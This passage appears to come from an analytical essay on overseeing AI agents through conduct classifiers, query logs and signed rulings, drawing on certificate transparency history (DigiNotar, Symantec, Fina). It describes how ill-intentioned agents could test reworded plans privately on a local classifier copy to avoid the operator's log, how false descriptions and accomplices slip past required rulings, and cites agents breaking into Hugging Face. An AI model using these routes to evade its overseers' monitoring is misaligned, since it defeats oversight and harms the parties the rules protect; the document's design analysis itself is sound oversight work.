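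The same copy is much more useful to an honest agent. If only 5% of the agent's 1,000 candidates are forbidden, the copy passes 5 forbidden actions and 855 permitted ones, so just 0.6% of what it passes is forbidden. In general, if a share q of the candidates is forbidden and the copy passes a share a of the forbidden ones and b of the permitted ones, the forbidden share of what it passes is qa/[qa + (1 − q)b]. This share rises with q, so a pass from the copy is less reliable when more of the candidates are forbidden.

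A pass rate of 10% for forbidden actions may also be optimistic. If the copy resembled the original only as closely as Llama Guard resembled WildGuard, it would pass about 39% of the forbidden actions and 98% of the permitted ones. More than 60% of what it passed would then be forbidden. (Neither of those classifiers is meant to be a copy of the other, so a deliberate copy should do better.)

Rewording makes the problem worse, because an agent that keeps changing the description of a forbidden plan until the copy passes it is selecting for wording that the copy misclassifies. The official classifier may share some of the copy's errors, especially if the copy was trained on its answers, but the agent can't tell which ones without querying the official classifier.

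If the agent does query the official classifier, the operator recovers part of the log. Suppose the agent submits only the 260 actions that passed its local check. The operator then sees 80 "forbidden" answers instead of 800, which is still conspicuous. But an agent with one plan could test its rewordings privately and submit only the last. The log would then contain only one of agent 7's three questions about supplier T, no more than an honest agent might ask.

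A user also can't learn from a copy whether anyone else will respect its verdict. The agents in *Normative Modules* had to learn which institution the community obeyed, and a private copy has no authority of its own. If R drops a supplier because the copy returned "permitted", other retailers will still judge R by the official verdict.

### When the official rules change

A copy becomes outdated when the original changes. Suppose the retailers' association forbids 20 of the 200 actions it used to permit. The old copy still passes 18 of them, so 98 of its 260 passes are now forbidden, or 38% instead of 31%. If the association relaxes its rules instead, the copy will reject actions that are now allowed, and an honest user will give up plans unnecessarily. In both cases, the format of the copy's answers stays the same.

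OpenAI updates the policies of its hosted Safety Reasoner faster than it could retrain a classifier. When it launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Someone who copied the answers in launch week might therefore be relying on rules that OpenAI meant to be temporary.

A small change to a policy can make previously safe content unsafe. *Regime-Conditional Verification* describes a deployer that adds a clause to its policy under which an answer is unsafe if it commits to helping with a harmful request. A copy that takes the written policy as input needs only the new clause, but one trained on old answers has to be retrained on new ones.

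A new model can also change the verdicts when the rules stay the same. In Qwen Team's tests on seven English sets of requests, Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9 and the older Llama Guard 3 averaged 79.4. Qwen Team was promoting a competing product, but the result suggests that a newer version doesn't necessarily apply the same rules more accurately.

The original model may give different answers to the same question. GPT-5 Nano, for example, runs with a fixed amount of randomness, and *Regime-Conditional Verification* stored one set of labels for reuse. An operator who wanted stable rulings would have to do something similar. Otherwise, some of the disagreement between copy and original would be due to chance.

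The operator could limit drift by publishing each change with a date and version number, so users can tell when their copy is out of date.

### Public rules and logged questions

Rules that agents are supposed to follow should be public and easy to consult, as they are in Hadfield and Weingast's model. A secret classifier can be used to punish an agent after it acts, but an honest agent can't consult it beforehand to find out what is allowed.

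A hosted classifier that answers everyone isn't secret in this sense. Its supporters can point out that every user gets the same current answer, the operator can fix a mistake for everyone at once, and repeated questions leave evidence. Some companies already keep their classifiers to themselves. Waibl and colleagues note that Anthropic typically runs its Constitutional Classifiers only around its own models and doesn't offer them separately. But those classifiers are meant to protect a product from misuse, not to teach outsiders a rule.

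One argument for publishing the weights is that a log would discourage some users. Another is accountability, because outsiders can test a published classifier on thousands of cases without the operator's permission and without looking like probing agents. They can check, for instance, whether it treats small suppliers worse than large ones. Vinay Rao of ROOST, an organisation that works on open safety tools and helped OpenAI with gpt-oss-safeguard, argues that organisations deserve to "freely study, modify and use critical safety technologies".

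Publishing the rules while keeping the classifier private is now less effective, because open-weight models can read a policy and apply it. Anyone can give the published rules to gpt-oss-safeguard and have a rough copy of the classifier the same afternoon, without collecting any of the official classifier's answers. Keeping the weights private still hides exactly where the official classifier draws the line in difficult cases, though this protection will probably weaken as open models improve.

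A more basic objection to only hosting the classifier is that a local check serves its purpose when it leads to compliance. If an agent learns from its own copy that it may not drop supplier T, and keeps T, the retailers have what they wanted from the rule, even if the agent would have preferred to break it and complied only because it feared the consequences. A log might have flagged that agent for its questions although it never did anything wrong.

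In the earlier example with a million agents, the operator flagged 600 of the 1,000 ill-intentioned ones when everyone asked openly. Publishing a copy would lose the operator at most those 600 flags. If private checks stopped 0.06% of the 999,000 honest agents from breaking a rule by mistake, they would prevent about 600 breaches, and a prevented breach is worth more than a flag that somebody still has to investigate. If a deliberate breach does 100 times as much harm as an accidental one, and every flag would have prevented a deliberate breach, private checks would have to stop 6% of the honest agents from breaking a rule to make up for the lost flags. Nobody has measured how many honest agents would check privately but not on the record.

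The argument from compliance is weakest for an agent that uses the local copy to find a description that passes, then does something else. If the description is true and the official verdict would also be "permitted", the agent has found a lawful plan and the operator has no reason to object. A log is useful against false descriptions, classifier errors and agents that go ahead after a "forbidden" verdict. An operator that expects few of these loses little by publishing the weights.

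The association could publish a copy for everyday use and keep an official hosted classifier for difficult cases. OpenAI does something similar, using small, fast classifiers to decide what Safety Reasoner should examine. Operators would then have to read the hosted log differently. Suppose an honest agent has 100 questions, 96 of them plainly permitted and four unclear, and the official answer to two of the unclear ones is "forbidden". If it sends all 100 to the hosted classifier, 2% of the answers in the log are "forbidden". If it settles the 96 on its own machine and sends only the other four, 50% are. An operator who judged agents by that percentage would suspect the ones that had used the published copy as intended.

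## Web certificates that browsers reject unless they are logged

An agent can avoid a query log because nothing it does requires a logged query. Web certificate logs are harder to avoid because most browsers reject a certificate that comes without proof of logging. Someone who keeps a false certificate out of the logs can't use it against people with such a browser.

### Certificates and the DigiNotar attack

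When someone visits a bank's website, the browser must check that the computer answering belongs to the bank. The site sends a certificate, a file that links the site's name to a public key, which the browser uses to check the site's digital signature. A certificate authority signs this file after checking that the applicant controls the name. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities they trust. Any authority on the list can generally issue a certificate for any site, so one careless authority is a risk to every site.

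DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues reconstructed in *Black Tulip* (2012) how an intruder entered its network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed false certificates on 19 July, revoked the ones it knew of, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the attack. But it had missed one for Google's sites, which attackers used in August to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 Google users, nearly all in Iran. The investigators eventually identified 531 false certificates and considered that list incomplete. The attack led to DigiNotar's bankruptcy, according to ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*.

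Prins (2011) reported in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* that the Google certificate's serial number didn't appear in DigiNotar's own records. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and someone had tampered with the logs. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that a lack of suspicious entries didn't show that nothing had happened. A clean record from such a log has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

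Another DigiNotar log was more reliable. A browser that receives a certificate may ask the authority whether it has revoked it, and DigiNotar's server recorded these requests. Requests about the Google certificate came from 298,140 addresses, and the investigators used this count to estimate the number of victims. They also found eight requests about a false Yahoo certificate from an address they connected with the intruder, who was presumably testing how the server would answer. DigiNotar noticed on 28 July that someone in Iran was checking false certificates. The Google certificate became public a month later because Chrome warned a user in Iran about it.

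### Submission, timestamp and check

The attack prompted Google engineers to design public logs that don't depend on the authority's honesty or security. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) published the design in *Certificate Transparency*, also known as RFC 6962. The logs let a site's owner find out about a false certificate, but they don't prevent an authority from issuing one.

Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a precertificate to a log. This is a draft with a marker that makes browsers reject it. The log checks that the draft's signatures lead back to an authority on its accepted list, which keeps out spam and shows who is responsible for each entry. The log immediately returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the entry within a fixed time. The authority copies the timestamp into the finished certificate.

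The browser already has the log's public key, so it can check the timestamp's signature without contacting the log. Many browsers require timestamps from at least two logs, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). An authority that wanted to hide a certificate would need help from two log operators.

Anyone can download the log entries and look for certificates that the named site never ordered. The rules treat a false draft as seriously as a false final certificate, so an authority can't excuse the draft by saying that it never issued the final version.

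### A tree with four entries

A timestamp is only a promise, and a dishonest log operator could break it or remove an entry later. Each log therefore arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which is built from hashes, short fingerprints of data. Nobody can feasibly find other data with the same fingerprint. Real logs use 32-byte fingerprints. The toy version below uses two-digit ones, and the fingerprint of a pair x and y is the last two digits of 3x + 7y.

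| Certificate | Its fingerprint | Fingerprint of its pair | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank | 12 | 51 | 52 |
| Google, which didn't order it | 45 | 51 | 52 |
| A newspaper | 30 | 57 | 52 |
| A shop | 81 | 57 | 52 |

For the first pair, 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, and keeping the last two digits gives 51. The second pair gives 57 in the same way. Combining these two results gives 3 × 51 + 7 × 57 = 552, so the fingerprint of the whole tree, called the root, is 52. The log signs the root together with the number of entries.

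To prove that the tree contains the Google certificate, the log supplies the fingerprints 12 and 57. An auditor who has the certificate computes its fingerprint, 45, combines it with 12 to get 51, combines that with 57 to get 52, and compares the result with the signed root. A log that had left the certificate out couldn't supply fingerprints that produce the signed root. In a tree of a million entries, the proof needs only 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes.

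A second kind of proof shows when a log has changed its earlier entries. Suppose the log had only the first three entries yesterday. The third had no partner, so yesterday's root was 63, the last two digits of 3 × 51 + 7 × 30 = 363. Overnight the log adds the shop's certificate and replaces the Google certificate with a harmless one whose fingerprint is 46. The first pair is now 58, and today's root is 73.

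An auditor who kept yesterday's root asks for proof that today's tree only adds to yesterday's. An honest log would supply 51, 30 and 81, which reproduce both 63 and 52. The dishonest log needs 58 to reach today's root, but with 58 yesterday's root comes out as 84 instead of 63. It has signed both 63 and 73 and can't reconcile them. (With two-digit fingerprints it could find a way to cheat by trial and error. With 32 bytes it couldn't.)

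A log could still keep two trees and show one to Google and the other to everyone else. Laurie and colleagues expected auditors to discover this promptly by comparing signed roots. But Laurie, Messeri and Stradling say in the later version of the standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party because methods for comparing roots are still in development.

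### The Google certificates from Symantec

On 1 January 2015, Chrome began requiring logging, at first only for "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. On 14 September that year, Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, issued an extended validation precertificate for google.com without Google's permission. Google found it in the logs and published the case four days later in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015). The precertificate was valid for one day, and Symantec explained that it came from an internal test.

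Symantec then said it had issued 23 such test certificates. Google found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). After another audit, Symantec reported a further 164 certificates for existing domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered, so its first count had included less than 1% of the total. Google required Symantec to log every certificate from 1 June 2016 and asked for an explanation and an outside audit.

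The more serious penalty came after security professionals reported further questionable certificates in January 2017, according to Silicon Republic's *Google finalises plans to distrust Symantec certificates*. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) announced that the browser would gradually stop trusting Symantec's system. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome 65 rejected certificates issued after 1 December 2017, and Chrome 66 rejected those issued before 1 June 2016, which Chromium considered most at risk. Symantec had issued these older certificates before it was required to log everything. Chrome 70 was to reject the rest in September 2018, according to eWeek's *Google Sets Deadline to Replace Symantec Website Certificates*. The logs supplied some of the evidence, but Symantec lost its trusted status because browser makers were willing to act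 on it.

Google could be certain that the Thawte precertificate was unauthorised because it knew it hadn't ordered one. An unauthorised certificate is itself a breach, unlike repeated questions in a query log. But the log entry didn't show a motive, and Google had no reason to believe that anyone had used the certificate against its users.

### Eighteen months in plain view

The address 1.1.1.1 belongs to a free Cloudflare service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Someone who impersonated the service could send people to the wrong sites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for this address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal testing.

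A post on the forum Hacker News drew attention to them on 1 September 2025. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, followed with a public report on 3 September, when three of the certificates were still valid. The first dated from 18 February 2024, so if Fina logged it when issuing it, it had stood in public logs for 561 days. (Cloudflare gives the dates from which the certificates were valid, not when they entered the logs.)

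| False certificate | In public logs? | Days from issue to public notice |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, for Google | No | 49 |
| Thawte, for Google | Yes | At most 4 |
| Fina's first, for 1.1.1.1 | Yes | About 561 |
| Fina's last, for 1.1.1.1 | Yes | About 6 |

Fina had revoked five of the 12 certificates within about half an hour of their start time. The other seven lasted from nine days to more than three months. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them, but it couldn't verify Fina's claim to have destroyed the private keys.

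Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the certificates because it operates certificate logs and a service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. But its system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses, and it hadn't switched on alerts for all of its own domains because there were too many for staff to review. Staff also misjudged two private reports before Zhang's message reached the right team. After declaring an incident, Cloudflare listed nine of the certificates in 15 minutes. As with the early malware submissions that nobody read, the evidence was easy to find for anyone who knew what to look for.

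Other readers quickly found more faulty Fina certificates, including one for an address that belongs to Oracle. The logs made it possible to find false certificates, but one still went unnoticed for a long time because discovery depended on someone reading the logs.

The browsers' logging rule also contributed little to this discovery. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's products didn't trust Fina by default, although Microsoft's did. Most programs that use a service like 1.1.1.1 don't require proof of logging, so Fina could have issued unlogged certificates for use against them. Cloudflare calls the detection lucky for that reason.

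### Logging built into the certificate

By late 2026, logs were accepting large volumes of certificates and publishing them quickly. Valsorda's incident report, *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (2026), describes a log that adds each accepted certificate within 60 seconds. Submissions jumped from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400. The log rejected most of them for half an hour but lost none that it had accepted. An authority can submit to another log when one is overloaded.

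Google is now developing a kind of certificate that an authority couldn't issue without putting it in a publicly verifiable log, according to Ahmed's *Google is rolling out quantum-resistant HTTPS certificates in Chrome*. Google wants to protect certificates against future quantum computers, but signatures that resist such computers are large. Google explains in The Hacker News' *Google Develops Merkle Tree Certificates to Enable Quantum-Resistant HTTPS in Chrome* (2026) that an authority would sign the root of a tree that may contain millions of certificates. The site would then send the browser a short proof that its certificate is in the tree, like the 12 and 57 in the example. Somebody would presumably still have to check that the authority shows everyone the same tree.

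Google was testing about 1,000 of these certificates with Cloudflare early in the year, each with an ordinary certificate as a backup. It plans to set the rules for admitting more authorities in the third quarter of 2027. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, chose the same design in June, according to Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026). In September, Cloudflare announced a new authority that will issue these certificates at scale, in *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026).

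### Demanding a ruling before a deal

A similar requirement could apply to agents. Suppose retailer R wants to replace supplier T with supplier U. Before accepting the order, U asks for a ruling from the retailers' association that the action is permitted. Agent 7 describes the plan to the association's conduct classifier, which returns a verdict with a signature that covers the description, the parties and the time. U checks the signature with the association's public key, much as a browser checks a timestamp, without contacting the association.

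A local copy of the classifier may reach the same verdict, but it can't sign the verdict without the association's private key. The association could therefore publish the classifier, let agents check privately, and still have a record of every deal for which someone demanded a signed ruling. R could also prove later that it had asked and what answer it had received. If the association kept its rulings in a Merkle tree, it couldn't quietly delete one that had become embarrassing.

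This scheme is an inference from web certificates. Laurie and colleagues say only that their mechanism could log any kind of data. Hadfield's proposal for registering agents would similarly require those who trade with an agent to check its registration. A registration shows who is responsible for the agent, but not whether a particular deal is permitted.

The browser's role is harder to copy. A few companies decide what nearly everyone's browser accepts, and they lose little by rejecting one certificate, whereas U would lose an order by refusing a deal that has no ruling. U has a reason to insist on a ruling only if it would lose more by dealing without one, for instance because the association's members boycott suppliers that do so. A payment service that refused to process deals without a ruling might match the browser better, because one such service handles the deals of many companies.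 If some suppliers don't ask for a ruling, agents can take forbidden deals to them, and the record is only as complete as Fina's was for programs that didn't require logging.

Experience with certificate logs also suggests that suppliers should be able to read rulings that name them. Google recognised a false certificate at once because it bore Google's name. Suppose agent 7 obtains a ruling by claiming that T delivered late on six of its last ten orders. The association can't tell whether this is true, but if T can see the ruling, it can check the claim against its own delivery records and object. A small supplier would probably need an automatic alert, since even Cloudflare, a large technology company, failed to keep watch over its own names.

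### What a required ruling would miss

An agent can describe one action and carry out another. U can compare the ruling with the order it receives, including the goods and price, but can't see R's reasons. Agent 7 might ask only whether R may buy from U, which sounds harmless, without mentioning T or the official. T would then find no ruling that names it.

Other forbidden acts need nobody's agreement. For example, R can let T's contract lapse, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need a willing partner there. When an act does need a partner, that partner may be an accomplice, such as an official who wants T gone and so won't ask for a ruling first.

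An example with invented numbers shows the combined effect of these gaps. Suppose ill-intentioned agents commit 1,000 forbidden acts, 60% of which need another party's agreement, and 80% of those parties demand a ruling. Then 480 acts leave a ruling in the log. If somebody recognises the false description in a quarter of these, 120 acts are discovered. Alerting the companies named in rulings could perhaps double that to 240. Persuading every remaining party to demand a ruling would raise it only from 120 to 150.

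An agent could also still test its rewordings unseen on a local copy and request a ruling only for the one that passes. But each ruling would record what the agent claimed, so an investigator could compare the claim with what happened, as a tax examiner does.

Such a log would expose much more private information than certificate logs do. Most website owners want visitors, but even certificate logs can help attackers, because the names in them sometimes reveal what software a company runs. If R's 1,000 agents each needed 20 rulings a day, the association would collect 7.3 million descriptions of R's business a year. It could publish only their fingerprints, which would be enough to prove that nobody had altered them, but then T couldn't search for its name. If the association alerted T instead, T would learn that R had considered dropping it, even if R decided against it. The association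 could avoid this by waiting until R had acted, but T would then get the warning later.

The association could also collect less by requiring rulings only for contracts above a certain value. Agents would then have a reason to split large contracts, as some bank customers split cash deposits to stay below the reporting threshold.
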